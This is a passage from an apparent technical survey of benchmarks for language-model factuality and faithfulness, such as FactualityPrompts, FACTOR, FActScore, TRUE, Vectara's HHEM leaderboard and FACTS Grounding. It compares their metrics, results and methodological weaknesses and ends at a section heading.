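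They ran each model with two decoding methods, or ways of choosing the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, which was 0.9 here. The table shows results for three of the models. The last column measures how much of the text ends in repeated phrases.

| Model and decoding | Entity error, true prompts | Entailment ratio, true prompts | Entity error, false prompts | Entailment ratio, false prompts | Repetition, true prompts |
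|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M, nucleus | 63.7% | 0.9% | 67.7% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 126M, greedy | 48.6% | 8.4% | 54.2% | 6.3% | 59.1% |
| 1.3B, nucleus | 52.4% | 2.9% | 56.8% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1.3B, greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 45.0% | 8.8% | 33.1% |
| 530B, nucleus | 33.3% | 11.8% | 40.5% | 7.3% | 0.1% |
| 530B, greedy | 20.9% | 31.9% | 28.0% | 19.9% | 15.9% |

Larger models generally did better, although under greedy decoding the 357-million-parameter model had a slightly higher entailment ratio than the 1.3-billion-parameter one. The overall trend is the opposite of an earlier result from TruthfulQA, a test on which larger models repeated popular misconceptions more often. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to their prompts, which mostly call for particular facts about people, places and works, and larger models can remember more of these.

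Greedy decoding beat nucleus sampling on both measures at every model size. Random sampling can easily introduce a factual error, since "Barack Obama was born in 1961" becomes false if the model samples 1962 instead. But greedy decoding produced very repetitive text, especially from the smaller models.

False prompts led to worse scores than true ones. Under nucleus sampling, the gap in entity error grew from 4 points for the smallest model to 7 for the largest. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger models understand the prompt better and so imitate its falsehood. For example, after the false claim that *Modern Family* is a Dutch sitcom, the largest model wrote that it was the first Dutch series produced in HD.

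Part of the gap may simply come from how FEVER's annotators made false claims, often by substituting a different person, place or thing. A continuation about the substitute will probably mention names that aren't on the annotated page, and those names count as errors even if the continuation is true.

### Factual-nucleus sampling

The same paper proposes a decoding method that falls between the two. Lee and colleagues reason that almost any opening to a sentence can lead to a true statement, but that fewer words keep it true as the sentence goes on. Factual-nucleus sampling therefore narrows the choice of tokens as each sentence gets longer:

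p_t = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ sets how quickly p shrinks, and ω is its lower limit. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the value is 0.9 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth. It reaches the lower limit at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence begins.

The next table gives results for the 1.3-billion-parameter model on true prompts. Diversity measures how many different four-word sequences appear across ten continuations of the same prompt.

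| Decoding | Entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.7 | 46.2% | 5.0% | 0.78 | 1.2% |
| Factual-nucleus, λ = 0.9, ω = 0.3 | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |

The model has the same factual knowledge in every row, but its entailment ratio more than triples between the first row and the third. A FactualityPrompts score therefore depends on the decoding settings as well as the model, and a comparison of two models that used different settings is weak evidence of which has more factual knowledge.

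Lowering p in ordinary nucleus sampling also makes text more factual and less diverse. Lee and colleagues report that their method produces more factual text than ordinary nucleus sampling at the same level of diversity. Chang and colleagues later tested the method on a different model and found an advantage only where diversity was low. They also doubt that errors cluster near the end of sentences in every language, or in computer code.

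The two measures disagreed in another experiment, in which Lee and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia. Plain Wikipedia text hardly changed its scores, so they put the page's title before every sentence to make clear whom a "he" or "she" referred to. Under factual-nucleus sampling, this reduced the entity error from 42.1% to 27.6%, but the entailment ratio also fell, from 10.1% to 8.7%. The model used more names that belonged on the page but didn't make more statements that the page supported. The entailment ratio rose, to 17.4%, only when the researchers also made the training concentrate on the second half of each sentence.

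The same combination reduced the 530-billion-parameter model's entity error to 14.5%, the lowest in the study. The paper also describes the model's entailment ratio of 25.5% as the highest, but the version without the extra training had reached 31.9% with greedy decoding. The trained model's text was far less repetitive, so it may still have been better overall. Since both the extra training and the test used Wikipedia, the gains might be smaller if the text were checked against another source.

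### Agreement with human judgement

To test whether the measures match human judgments of factuality, Lee and colleagues had three people check 200 continuations against Wikipedia. Two were crowd workers, and the third, whom the paper calls an expert, was one of its authors. Annotators marked a continuation as factual if they found evidence for it anywhere in Wikipedia.

| Human labels | Correlation with entailment ratio | Correlation with entity error |
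|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.81 | −0.77 |
| Majority of all three | 0.47 | −0.46 |

The expert had one of the three votes, so the majority could differ from the expert only when both crowd workers did. The lower correlations mean this happened fairly often. The expert spent more time on each continuation and may well have been right, but had also helped design the measures, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the automatic scores during labelling. The sample also deliberately covered a range of scores, which tends to produce higher correlations than a set of similar continuations would. The often-quoted 0.81 is therefore probably optimistic.

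In a second comparison, Chang and colleagues tested their method, REAL sampling (unrelated to the training method called REAL that Deng and colleagues used), against nucleus sampling and contrastive decoding. REAL sampling predicts where the generator is likely to make something up and narrows its choice of tokens there. Contrastive decoding favours tokens that are much more likely under a large model than under a small one. Crowd workers used the internet to rate 100 continuations from each method on a scale from 1 to 5, and the automatic measures covered 28,000 continuations.

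| Decoding method | Entity error | Entailment ratio | Human rating of factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus, p = 0.6 | 40.2% | 7.9% | 2.15 |
| REAL sampling | 38.9% | 9.4% | 2.32 |
| Contrastive decoding | 40.0% | 9.4% | 2.47 |
| Both combined | 38.5% | 11.4% | 2.48 |

The same methods rank best and worst in the human ratings and on the automatic measures. But REAL sampling and contrastive decoding have the same entailment ratio, and people preferred contrastive decoding even though it has the higher entity error. Adding REAL sampling to contrastive decoding raised the entailment ratio by two points but barely changed the human rating. With only 100 continuations per method and a correlation of 0.37 between pairs of workers rating the same text, these small differences may be noise. The measures seem good enough to detect a large improvement but not to rank methods that are close together.

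### Wikipedia as the answer key

A low entailment ratio doesn't mean the rest of the text is false. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model got 2.9% with nucleus sampling, the other 97% included true statements that the page omits and statements supported by parts of the page that the sentence search missed. Whether some statements are true also depends on when they were written. With greedy decoding, the largest model continued the lung cancer prompt with the American Cancer Society's estimate of new cases "this year". Such an estimate could be right for one year and wrong for the next, and an encyclopedia page might not give an estimate for either year.

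Repetition creates the opposite problem, because a model can score well without adding anything. After the prompt "Cara Delevingne had a role in a film", the largest model with greedy decoding kept writing the same sentence. A repeated true claim should score perfectly on both measures, because its names appear on the page and the page supports it. Lee and colleagues report repetition and diversity separately for this reason. Those figures show when a model is stuck in a loop, but not when it rewords the prompt once and then makes false statements, which go unscored because the code scores only the first sentence. Chang and colleagues scored three sentences and found much the same differences between decoding methods, so scoring only the first probably doesn't affect such comparisons much.

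Some of the prompts are doubtful as well. One of the "factual" ones states that David Beckham plays for LA Galaxy, but he retired in 2013, and FEVER's copy of Wikipedia dates from 2017. The paper's improved model correctly wrote in its continuation that he retired in 2013.

The main limitation of FactualityPrompts as a test of faithfulness is that the model is not given the Wikipedia page. It has to rely on what it learned in training, so the benchmark measures factuality. A model that recalls Wikipedia well can score highly even if it adds unsupported details when summarising a document, and poor recall can lower the score of a model that summarises accurately. Testing faithfulness would require giving the model the page and telling it to use nothing else, which is close to what FACTS Grounding does.

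The benchmark is also poorly suited to chat assistants. An assistant that receives only a false claim is likely to correct it or ask what the user wants, and the filter removes any sentence with a question mark or the word "I". The score would then cover only the sentences written in an encyclopedic style.

### FACTOR: choosing between a true sentence and false ones

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* that FactualityPrompts over-represents common facts and leaves out rare ones, because it scores whatever a model writes. Their alternative, FACTOR, uses facts chosen in advance and doesn't require the model to write anything.

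Each FACTOR example has the beginning of a real text and four possible next sentences. One is the original, and the other three are false variations written by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. In one original sentence, a man named Donne becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. In one false version the year is 1987, and in another he declines the post. Because the changes are small, it is hard to pick the true sentence by its style, much as in the symmetric pairs that Schuster and colleagues built from FEVER.

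The model being tested assigns a probability to each sentence c after the opening t, and its score for the sentence is the average per token:

score(c) = log p(c | t) / (number of tokens in c)

The model is right if the true sentence gets the highest score. For example, a true sentence of 20 tokens with a total log-probability of −40 scores −2.0, while a false one of 24 tokens with a total log-probability of −45.6 scores −1.9. The model would be wrong here, even though it assigned the false sentence a lower total probability.

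Muhlgay and colleagues built three sets, with 2,994 examples from Wikipedia, 1,036 from news articles and 236 from answers to questions for experts. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best models they tested, which had up to 66 billion parameters, scored 58%, 68% and 56% on the three sets. Giving the models related Wikipedia passages improved their scores on the Wikipedia set. In a manual check, nearly all of the sentences meant to be false were false. However, about one in eight of those in the Wikipedia set contradicted itself or the text before it, so a model could sometimes rule it out without knowing the fact.

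FACTOR measures a model's preference between true and false sentences, which might not carry over to what the model writes. The researchers tested this with two models that had similar general skill at predicting Wikipedia text but different FACTOR scores, OPT-66B (57.7%) and GPT-J 6B (53.5%). Each model continued a text from the point where the true and false sentences diverge, and people checked whether the continuation stated the fact correctly. More than half of the usable continuations didn't mention the fact at all. Of those that did, 38.8% of OPT-66B's and 24.8% of GPT-J's were correct.

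| Model | Right when it had preferred the true sentence | Right when it had preferred the false one |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | 46.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-J 6B | 30.0% | 10.5% |

Both models were clearly more likely to write a correct statement when they preferred the true sentence, but they were still wrong more often than right. FACTOR is therefore useful for comparing models' knowledge of a fixed set of facts, but much less useful for estimating how many errors a reader would find in their text. The check covered only two models, so it is also weak evidence that FACTOR would rank other models correctly.

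FACTOR's data can also test checkers, since each example pairs a context with sentences known to be true or false. *FactReasoner* (2025) uses the news and expert sets to measure how well two models predict entailment.

### FActScore: checking one fact at a time

FactualityPrompts gives a whole continuation one verdict, so a single wrong name can cancel several correct facts. FActScore, another measure from 2023, has a language model split a longer text into atomic facts, the smallest statements that someone can check separately. It then checks each of them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports:

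FActScore = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts in the text

The earlier sentence about Michael Hoffman and Gayle Forman contains three facts: Hoffman directed the film, it comes from a novel, and Forman wrote the novel. Two of the three are right, so its FActScore would be 67%, whereas the entailment ratio counts the whole sentence as a failure. The model is usually asked to write a biography of a named person, which gives it room to make many claims. Like FactualityPrompts, FActScore measures factuality, because the model doesn't see the Wikipedia page. Researchers could use the same procedure to measure faithfulness by giving the model a document and checking each fact against it.

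The result depends on how the text is split into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compares extraction methods and tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it was extracted from. It cites earlier work in which 86% to 98% of claims did, depending on the method. With the weakest method, about one claim in seven would contain something the generated text didn't clearly state, and any error in that claim would still be counted as the generator's.

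FActScore also has only two labels. *FactReasoner* compares it with methods that separate contradicted facts from undecided ones. In one comparison using Llama 3.1 70B, FActScore's method counted 23 facts as supported and 7 as unsupported, while a method with three labels counted 23 as supported, 3 as contradicted and 4 as undecided. More than half of the apparent errors may therefore have been statements that the sources neither supported nor contradicted.

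### Saying less to score higher

Because FActScore is a proportion, a model can raise it by writing less. A biography with one correct fact and no wrong ones scores 100%, while one with 24 correct facts and 6 wrong ones scores 80%. Most readers would learn more from the second, although they wouldn't know which facts to distrust.

One remedy is F1@K, which *FactReasoner* reports alongside the plain proportion of facts that are supported. It treats K supported facts as a complete answer, and takes the harmonic mean of that proportion and the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1. If K is 30, the biography with one fact scores 0.06 and the longer one scores 0.80. A higher K favours long answers more, and a value that suits a biography would be far too high for a question with a one-sentence answer.

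This trade-off differs from the one between factuality and diversity in the 2022 experiments. Diversity is how much several continuations of the same prompt vary, while informativeness is how much a reader learns from a single text, so one can change without the other. In Chang and colleagues' human ratings, the methods that produced more factual text also scored slightly higher for informativeness, although pairs of workers hardly agreed on the informativeness ratings.

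Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to let users choose the balance. A user asks for a biography and states how much of it must be correct, for example 90%. To create training examples, the researchers had Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023, write biographies, and had GPT-4 split them into atomic facts. They then asked Mistral-7B whether each fact was true, and removed those with the lowest confidence until the rest met the target. GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. After training on these examples, Mistral-7B wrote biographies of 183 other people. The table shows how many of these biographies met each target according to FActScore.

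| Method | At least 80% correct | At least 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about accuracy | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model to be accurate didn't help, and even after training the model improved but still missed each target more than three quarters of the time. Oddly, the trained model met the strictest target most often, even though an entirely correct biography also meets the two easier ones. A user who needed only 80% accuracy would therefore have done better to ask for 100%. This is probably because the model wrote much less when asked for certainty, and a short text has fewer chances to be wrong.

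The value of the shorter biographies depends on how information is counted, and Gong and colleagues define this in two ways. In the introduction, they count supported facts relative to the length of the text, but in their description of the experiment, they count all facts, right or wrong. Under the second definition, a model can become more informative by inventing things. They report that, at similar accuracy, the trained model included slightly more facts than the untrained model with the same instruction. They tested only one model with 7 billion parameters, so larger models may follow such instructions much better.

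Researchers were still using FactualityPrompts to compare decoding methods in 2024. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (2024) had models write eight continuations of each prompt and reported both of the benchmark's factuality measures, along with diversity and repetition. The benchmark suits this kind of comparison because the model stays the same and only the choice of tokens changes. For longer answers from chat models, checking atomic facts is more practical, since it doesn't depend on the first sentence after a prompt and can show which statement is wrong.

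## TRUE: the same checkers on verification claims and on summaries

Measures such as FActScore are only as good as the checker they use, and a checker that does well on FEVER may do worse on text that a model wrote. *TRUE* allows a direct comparison by putting eleven existing datasets into one format, among them FEVER, VitaminC and five sets of summaries, and running the same twelve checkers on them. The checkers are from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are now useful mainly for showing how results differ between datasets.

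### One format for eleven datasets

Every example in TRUE has a source, a text to check and a label for whether the source supports the whole text. The summaries come from two collections of news articles: CNN/DailyMail, where summaries usually have several sentences, and XSum, where they have one. The original labels took many forms, so each dataset needed its own rule for converting them to "supported" or "not supported".

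| Dataset | Text to check | Counts as supported if |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Claims about Wikipedia | The label is Supported |
| VitaminC | Claims about edited Wikipedia sentences | The label is Supported |
| FRANK | Summaries from both collections | Most annotators accept every sentence |
| SummEval | CNN/DailyMail summaries | All three experts rate its consistency 5 out of 5 |
| QAGS (two sets) | Summaries, one set from each collection | Most annotators accept every sentence |
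| MNBM (from Maynez and colleagues) | XSum summaries | Most annotators find no hallucination |

Three of the other datasets contain conversational statements, each with a passage that should support it. The last, PAWS, contains pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. It fits the format less well, because a sentence that repeats only half of its source is not a paraphrase, even though the source supports it.

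The conversion discards much of what the annotators recorded. It merges FEVER's refuted and undecided claims, and it gives a summary with one wrong word the same label as one that is wrong throughout. In SummEval, a summary that two experts rated 5 and the third rated 4 counts the same as one that all three rated 1. FRANK's annotators also sorted errors by type, such as a wrong name or a pronoun that refers to the wrong person, but the converted labels omit this. *TRUE* argued that finer labels could wait because models made so many errors in 2022, but that argument is weaker now that the best models make fewer.

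This version of FEVER also removes the search for evidence by supplying a text with each claim. As in other versions that supply evidence, the texts chosen for the NotEnoughInfo claims could have raised the scores by making those claims easy to classify.

### Scores from 2022

The best single checker was an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, trained on Adversarial NLI, a set of statements that people wrote to fool earlier models. Its score is the probability that the source entails the text. FactCC, a much smaller model, learned from artificial summaries that a program made by applying rules such as swapping names. The simplest checker in the table measures how many words the text and its source share.

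The last three columns give ROC AUC multiplied by 100, so a checker that scored at random would get 50. Lengths are median token counts, and a token here is roughly a whole word.

| Dataset | Source length | Text length | Supported | Entailment model | FactCC | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 44 | 8 | 35.1% | 93.2 | 61.9 | 51.8 |
| VitaminC | 26 | 12 | 49.9% | 88.3 | 56.3 | 61.4 |
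| FRANK | 550 | 40 | 33.2% | 89.4 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| SummEval | 367 | 61 | 81.6% | 80.5 | 75.9 | 61.4 |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | 325 | 47 | 48.1% | 82.1 | 76.4 | 63.8 |
| QAGS, XSum | 339 | 18 | 48.5% | 83.8 | 64.9 | 51.1 |
| MNBM | 287 | 19 | 10.2% | 77.9 | 59.4 | 46.2 |
| Q² dialogue | 21 | 15 | 57.7% | 72.7 | 63.7 | 65.9 |

The entailment model averages 82.7 on the five sets of summaries, about ten points below its FEVER score. FactCC does better on summaries, averaging 70.6 against 61.9 on FEVER. A checker's summary score therefore can't be found by subtracting a fixed amount from its FEVER score.

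The two checkers with the highest FEVER scores also had the highest averages on summaries. The entailment model came first on both, and Q², which generates questions from the text, answers them from the source and compares the answers, came second. (The dialogue set in the table, also called Q², is from the same researchers.) Word overlap came last on both. But FEVER was little help in ranking the five checkers in between. Their FEVER scores range from 59.5 to 72.6, while their averages on summaries are all between 68 and 71. QuestEval, which also uses questions, has the highest FEVER score of the five and the lowest average on summaries.

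These rankings leave out SummaC, which was trained on VitaminC and some FEVER examples. SummaC compares each summary sentence with every source sentence, keeps the score of the best match, and averages those scores across the summary. It scored 80.2 on the summaries, so training on verification claims can produce a good checker of summaries. Averaging the scores of SummaC, Q² and the entailment model gave the best results overall, but these were still ten points lower on summaries (84.6) than on FEVER (94.7).

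### Why the scores differ

In *Mycelium*, their survey of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov write the score of a checker d on a benchmark B as an average over the benchmark's examples:

S(d; B) = average of μ(verdict, label)

Here μ is the scoring rule, and the verdict is the checker's output converted to the benchmark's format. *TRUE* uses the same scoring rule and format for every dataset, so differences in a checker's scores between datasets must come from the examples and how annotators labelled them.

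Source length could explain why the checkers do worse on summaries. When the researchers grouped examples from all the datasets except VitaminC by source length, the three best checkers did worse on sources of more than 200 tokens. But nearly all the long sources belong to summaries, so any other difficulty with summaries would look like an effect of length. The pattern also doesn't hold among the summary datasets. The entailment model scored highest on FRANK, which has the longest sources, and lowest on MNBM, which has the shortest. The researchers were surprised that two of the checkers still scored above 82.5 on sources of more than 500 tokens. This may be because that group includes at least half of FRANK, where the checkers did unusually well.

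The length of the checked text doesn't explain the gap either. The two QAGS sets come from the same study and have sources of similar length, but the CNN/DailyMail summaries are more than twice as long as the XSum ones. The entailment model scored about the same on both sets, while Q² scored 70.9 on the shorter summaries and 83.5 on the longer ones.

The share of supported examples doesn't directly affect ROC AUC, but it strongly affects accuracy. With thresholds chosen to balance the two kinds of error, the entailment model's accuracy was 90.2% on FEVER, 72.9% on SummEval and 66.7% on MNBM. Giving every summary the more common label would have been more accurate on SummEval (81.6%) and MNBM (89.8%), even though the model ranked the summaries far better than chance.

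Word overlap fails on FEVER because supported and unsupported claims overlap with their sources almost equally. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.276 for supported claims and 0.258 for unsupported ones. In MNBM, unsupported summaries overlap slightly more than supported ones, which puts the score below 50. The high score on FRANK may partly reflect its mixture of CNN/DailyMail and XSum summaries. If the long CNN/DailyMail summaries repeat more of their articles and are more often supported than the XSum ones, a checker could score well just by telling the two collections apart.

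That leaves the origin of the errors as the most likely explanation. The entailment model was trained on short statements written by people who were trying to make errors hard to notice, and FEVER's claims are also short statements written by people. The dialogue set also has short texts, and its sources are shorter than FEVER's, but models wrote the replies. The entailment model scored only 72.7 there, lower than on any set of summaries.

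Dialogue has its own difficulty, though, because replies can include personal statements such as "I've never heard of stamps", which the source can't support and a checker should ignore. The researchers attributed 10 of the 62 dialogue errors they examined to such statements. They also found 10 wrong labels in a random sample of 100 examples from the whole collection, and 35 among 80 examples that all three of the best checkers had misjudged. If wrong labels are more common in summaries and dialogue than in FEVER, they would account for some of the gap.

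FactCC's results fit the same explanation. It does best on CNN/DailyMail summaries and barely beats chance on VitaminC, so the ability to recognise errors made by simple rules seems to transfer poorly. FactCC's small size can't be the only reason. A smaller version of the entailment model averaged 76.8 over the nine datasets other than FEVER and VitaminC, ten points more than FactCC. That version is still larger than FactCC, though.

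### Vectara's leaderboards

Current summarisation benchmarks use checkers like these to rank language models. Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, has run one since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. Each model summarised the same short articles, which came from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia and had a median length of 217 words. Vectara then used its own checker, HHEM, to classify each summary as containing hallucinations or not. The company eventually tested more than 130 models this way.

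By late 2025, the best models' scores were too close for the test to separate them. Vectara replaced the roughly 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Their subjects include law, medicine and finance, and about half are difficult texts such as technical manuals. The prompt requires the model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary below 20% of the passage's length. HHEM scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

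Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at launch, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest model, had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were above 10%. Vectara has continued to add models. DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* page lists a May 2026 update and gives HHEM-2.3 as the current judge.

The percentages depend on HHEM's errors. Suppose it catches 70% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 3% of faithful ones. HHEM would then report a rate of 5.7% for a model that is unfaithful 4% of the time, and 9.7% for one that is unfaithful 10% of the time. It would rank the two models correctly, but the difference between them would shrink from 6 points to 4. If HHEM raised more false alarms on one model's style of writing, the ranking could be wrong too. False alarms can't be very common on every style, because HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5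 Flash-Lite's summaries, but that figure doesn't show how many errors it missed.

Tamber and colleagues tested an open version of HHEM and other checkers on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. When judging whole summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open had an average balanced accuracy of 65.8%, while GPT-4o had the highest average, 77.4%. Every checker that judged whole summaries did worst or nearly worst on FaithBench, where none got above 69%. FaithBench contains ten models' summaries of 75 articles from the original leaderboard. The articles were chosen from those on which several checkers, including HHEM, had often disagreed, so the scores show how checkers handle difficult cases and would be too pessimistic for ordinary summaries.

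As a remedy, Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article with the errors already marked by people. On FaithBench, o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with the other nine annotated summaries. It caught 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries and accepted 176 of 203 faithful ones. These figures exclude summaries that annotators considered questionable or whose additions were true and harmless. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 summaries with harmless additions.

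The method works only for articles people have already annotated, so it suits a leaderboard with fixed articles better than a product that must check new documents. It may also be weaker on errors unlike those in the earlier summaries. Tamber and colleagues describe a second Vectara leaderboard that uses FaithJudge for summaries, answers to questions and texts written from structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates for selected models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

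### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding tests more than summarization. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes its 1,719 requests, half of which are private so that developers can't tune their models to them. About 42% ask for some kind of summary and 32% for particular facts, and the rest include comparisons, explanations and lists of pros and cons. The documents average 2,500 tokens, with a maximum of 32,000. The people who wrote the requests were told to avoid any that needed calculation or expert knowledge, so the benchmark reveals little about the abilities that ClaimDB and SciFact test.

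A response fails if it contains even one claim that the document doesn't support. On its own, this rule would reward evasive answers, so the judges also disqualify responses that don't address the request. For example, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this answer, but the answer doesn't tell the user what the challenges were. Vectara's leaderboard has a weaker safeguard, since it reports how often each model refuses to write a summary but doesn't check whether the summaries are too vague.

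The first version used three judge models. In a test against human labels, using the prompts Jacovi and colleagues selected, the judges wrongly accepted 32% to 56% of ungrounded responses. *The FACTS Leaderboard* describes the second version, which has the same requests but only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Its published results for both judges on 320 labelled responses imply the counts below.

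| Judge | Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | Ungrounded responses rejected (of 68) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 | 75.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| Accepts everything | 252 | 0 | 78.8% | 50.0% |

Both judges are less accurate than one that accepts every response, though their balanced accuracy is much higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted more than half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones.

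A model's final score is the average share of its responses that the two judges accept, after disqualifications. In December 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). By March 2026 GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest.

These scores may be closer to the maximum than they look. If the judges made errors at the same rates as in the test, a model whose responses were all grounded would score only about 78%, and a model with no grounded responses would still score about 42%. But o4-mini scored 29.3%, so either the judges are stricter with some models than the test suggests or many of its responses were disqualified. The 78% estimate is therefore uncertain, but a score of 76% doesn't mean that 24% of the responses were unfaithful.

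Both judges also rank in the top three on the leaderboard they help score, and language models tend to favour their own writing. This bias can't explain the whole ranking, since GPT-5.1, from the same company as GPT-5, scored only 50.0%.

The leaderboards agree on some comparisons, such as FACTS Grounding and FaithJudge both placing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash well ahead of GPT-4.1. But Gemini 3 Pro has a hallucination rate of 13.6% on one test and a failure rate of 31% on another, and the two tests use different requests, documents and judges. These figures can't both be its general rate of unfaithfulness.

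### What verification claims test that summaries don't

Verification datasets contain deliberate errors of known kinds. FEVER's annotators altered claims using six types of mutation, and each contrasting pair in VitaminC isolates one changed fact. Researchers can therefore make as many examples of an error as they need and find out which part of the source a checker responds to. In summarisation datasets, annotators can label the type of error only after a model has made it. FRANK and several newer datasets include these labels, but they have few examples of the errors that models rarely make.

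Belikova and Rykov call errors "synthetic" if someone creates them directly and "natural" if a model makes them while doing its ordinary task. They call errors "semi-natural" if researchers provoke a model into making them, for example by withholding the text it needs to answer a question. They warn that results on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. The results in *TRUE* support this warning for FactCC but less so for the entailment model, which was trained on deliberately difficult statements and still did well on summaries, so how the errors were made probably matters more than whether they were planted.

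FEVER also separates contradictions from missing information, but this isn't unique to verification datasets. Belikova and Rykov point out that RAGTruth, whose labelled texts include summaries, distinguishes conflicts with the source from baseless additions, and divides each into evident and subtle cases. FEVER's advantage is that its test set has equal numbers of refuted and undecided claims, which makes it easier to measure how often a checker confuses the two, as long as the labels are kept separate.

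The original FEVER task requires a system to find evidence among millions of Wikipedia pages. Summarisation benchmarks don't test this because they supply the document, and neither do the versions of FEVER used to test checkers, which supply the evidence. That evidence has a median length of 44 tokens, so a checker has little to search through. Checking a summary against a long article, as in FRANK, involves more searching because the checker has to find the relevant passage.

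Some verification claims are so odd that no summariser would write them. *TRUE* includes the FEVER claim "Ron Weasley is a President", whose source describes him as a character in the *Harry Potter* series. Such claims can expose a checker that reacts to a familiar name and ignores the rest, but they also make the average FEVER claim easier than a typical model error. One summary in *TRUE* states that the police questioned a French politician and his wife "over claims she worked illegally", but the article refers to claims that she was paid for fake work. The names and events are right, and the difference between illegal work and fake work is easy to miss. Q² gave this summary a high score because most of its questions had the same answer in both texts.

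### What summaries test that verification claims don't

Summaries written by models contain real model errors, but the models become outdated. The summaries in *TRUE* come from systems much weaker than current ones. Tamber and colleagues included a newer collection of such summaries, AggreFact, on which the best checker reached a balanced accuracy of 82.6%. The same checker scored between 63% and 69% on FaithBench, which has summaries from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models may make subtler errors, but much of the difference could be because the articles in FaithBench were deliberately chosen to be difficult. Dialogue datasets can also contain real model errors.

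Long sources are a clearer advantage. FEVER's longest supplied text in *TRUE* has 286 tokens, while Vectara and FACTS Grounding use documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Vectara reports that hallucination rates tend to rise with article length. This doesn't prove that models misread long articles more often, because the prompt limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length, so a longer article allows a longer summary with more chances for error. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that a summary contains an error is 4.9% with 5 claims and 18.2% with 20. HHEM may also raise more false alarms when it has more text to search.

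A summary sentence often combines several facts, whereas a FEVER claim usually states one. Splitting summaries into separate claims should make them more like FEVER, and Tamber and colleagues tested whether this helps. The table gives average balanced accuracy on their four sets of summaries. For the two general language models, the scores on whole summaries come from the better of two prompts.

| Checker | Separate claims | Whole summary |
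|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 355 million parameters | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting summaries into separate claims helped Llama and the small version of MiniCheck considerably but hurt the larger MiniCheck and GPT-4o. A language model did the splitting, which could have introduced errors or removed context that a stronger checker would have used. The language models also had a different prompt for separate claims, which makes their two columns less comparable. Still, the results suggest that a strong checker's ability to judge whole summaries involves more than judging isolated claims, and a test made only of short claims would miss the difference.

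The choice of unit also affects tests that ask a checker to mark the exact words that are wrong. In an illustration by Belikova and Rykov, the same marked passage scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or whole sentences. Human annotators also disagree about where an error begins and ends. In a dataset that keeps each annotator's markings, 22% of the pairs that differed marked the same errors, but one annotator's boundaries fell inside the other's. FEVER avoids the problem by giving the whole claim one label, but it can't show whether a checker can identify the wrong word.

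Summaries can show how often a model makes errors under ordinary conditions. FEVER can't, because its creators decided how many claims of each kind to put in the test set. But the error rate in a set of summaries depends on the models, the articles and how strictly annotators judged. In *TRUE*, the share of supported summaries ranges from 10.2% in MNBM to 81.6% in SummEval. The best estimate for a particular model would come from having people check a random sample of its summaries of the kind of document that matters to the user. Vectara's leaderboard comes closer to this than any verification dataset, although a model, HHEM, does the checking instead of people.

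## LLM-AggreFact: labelled claims written by language models

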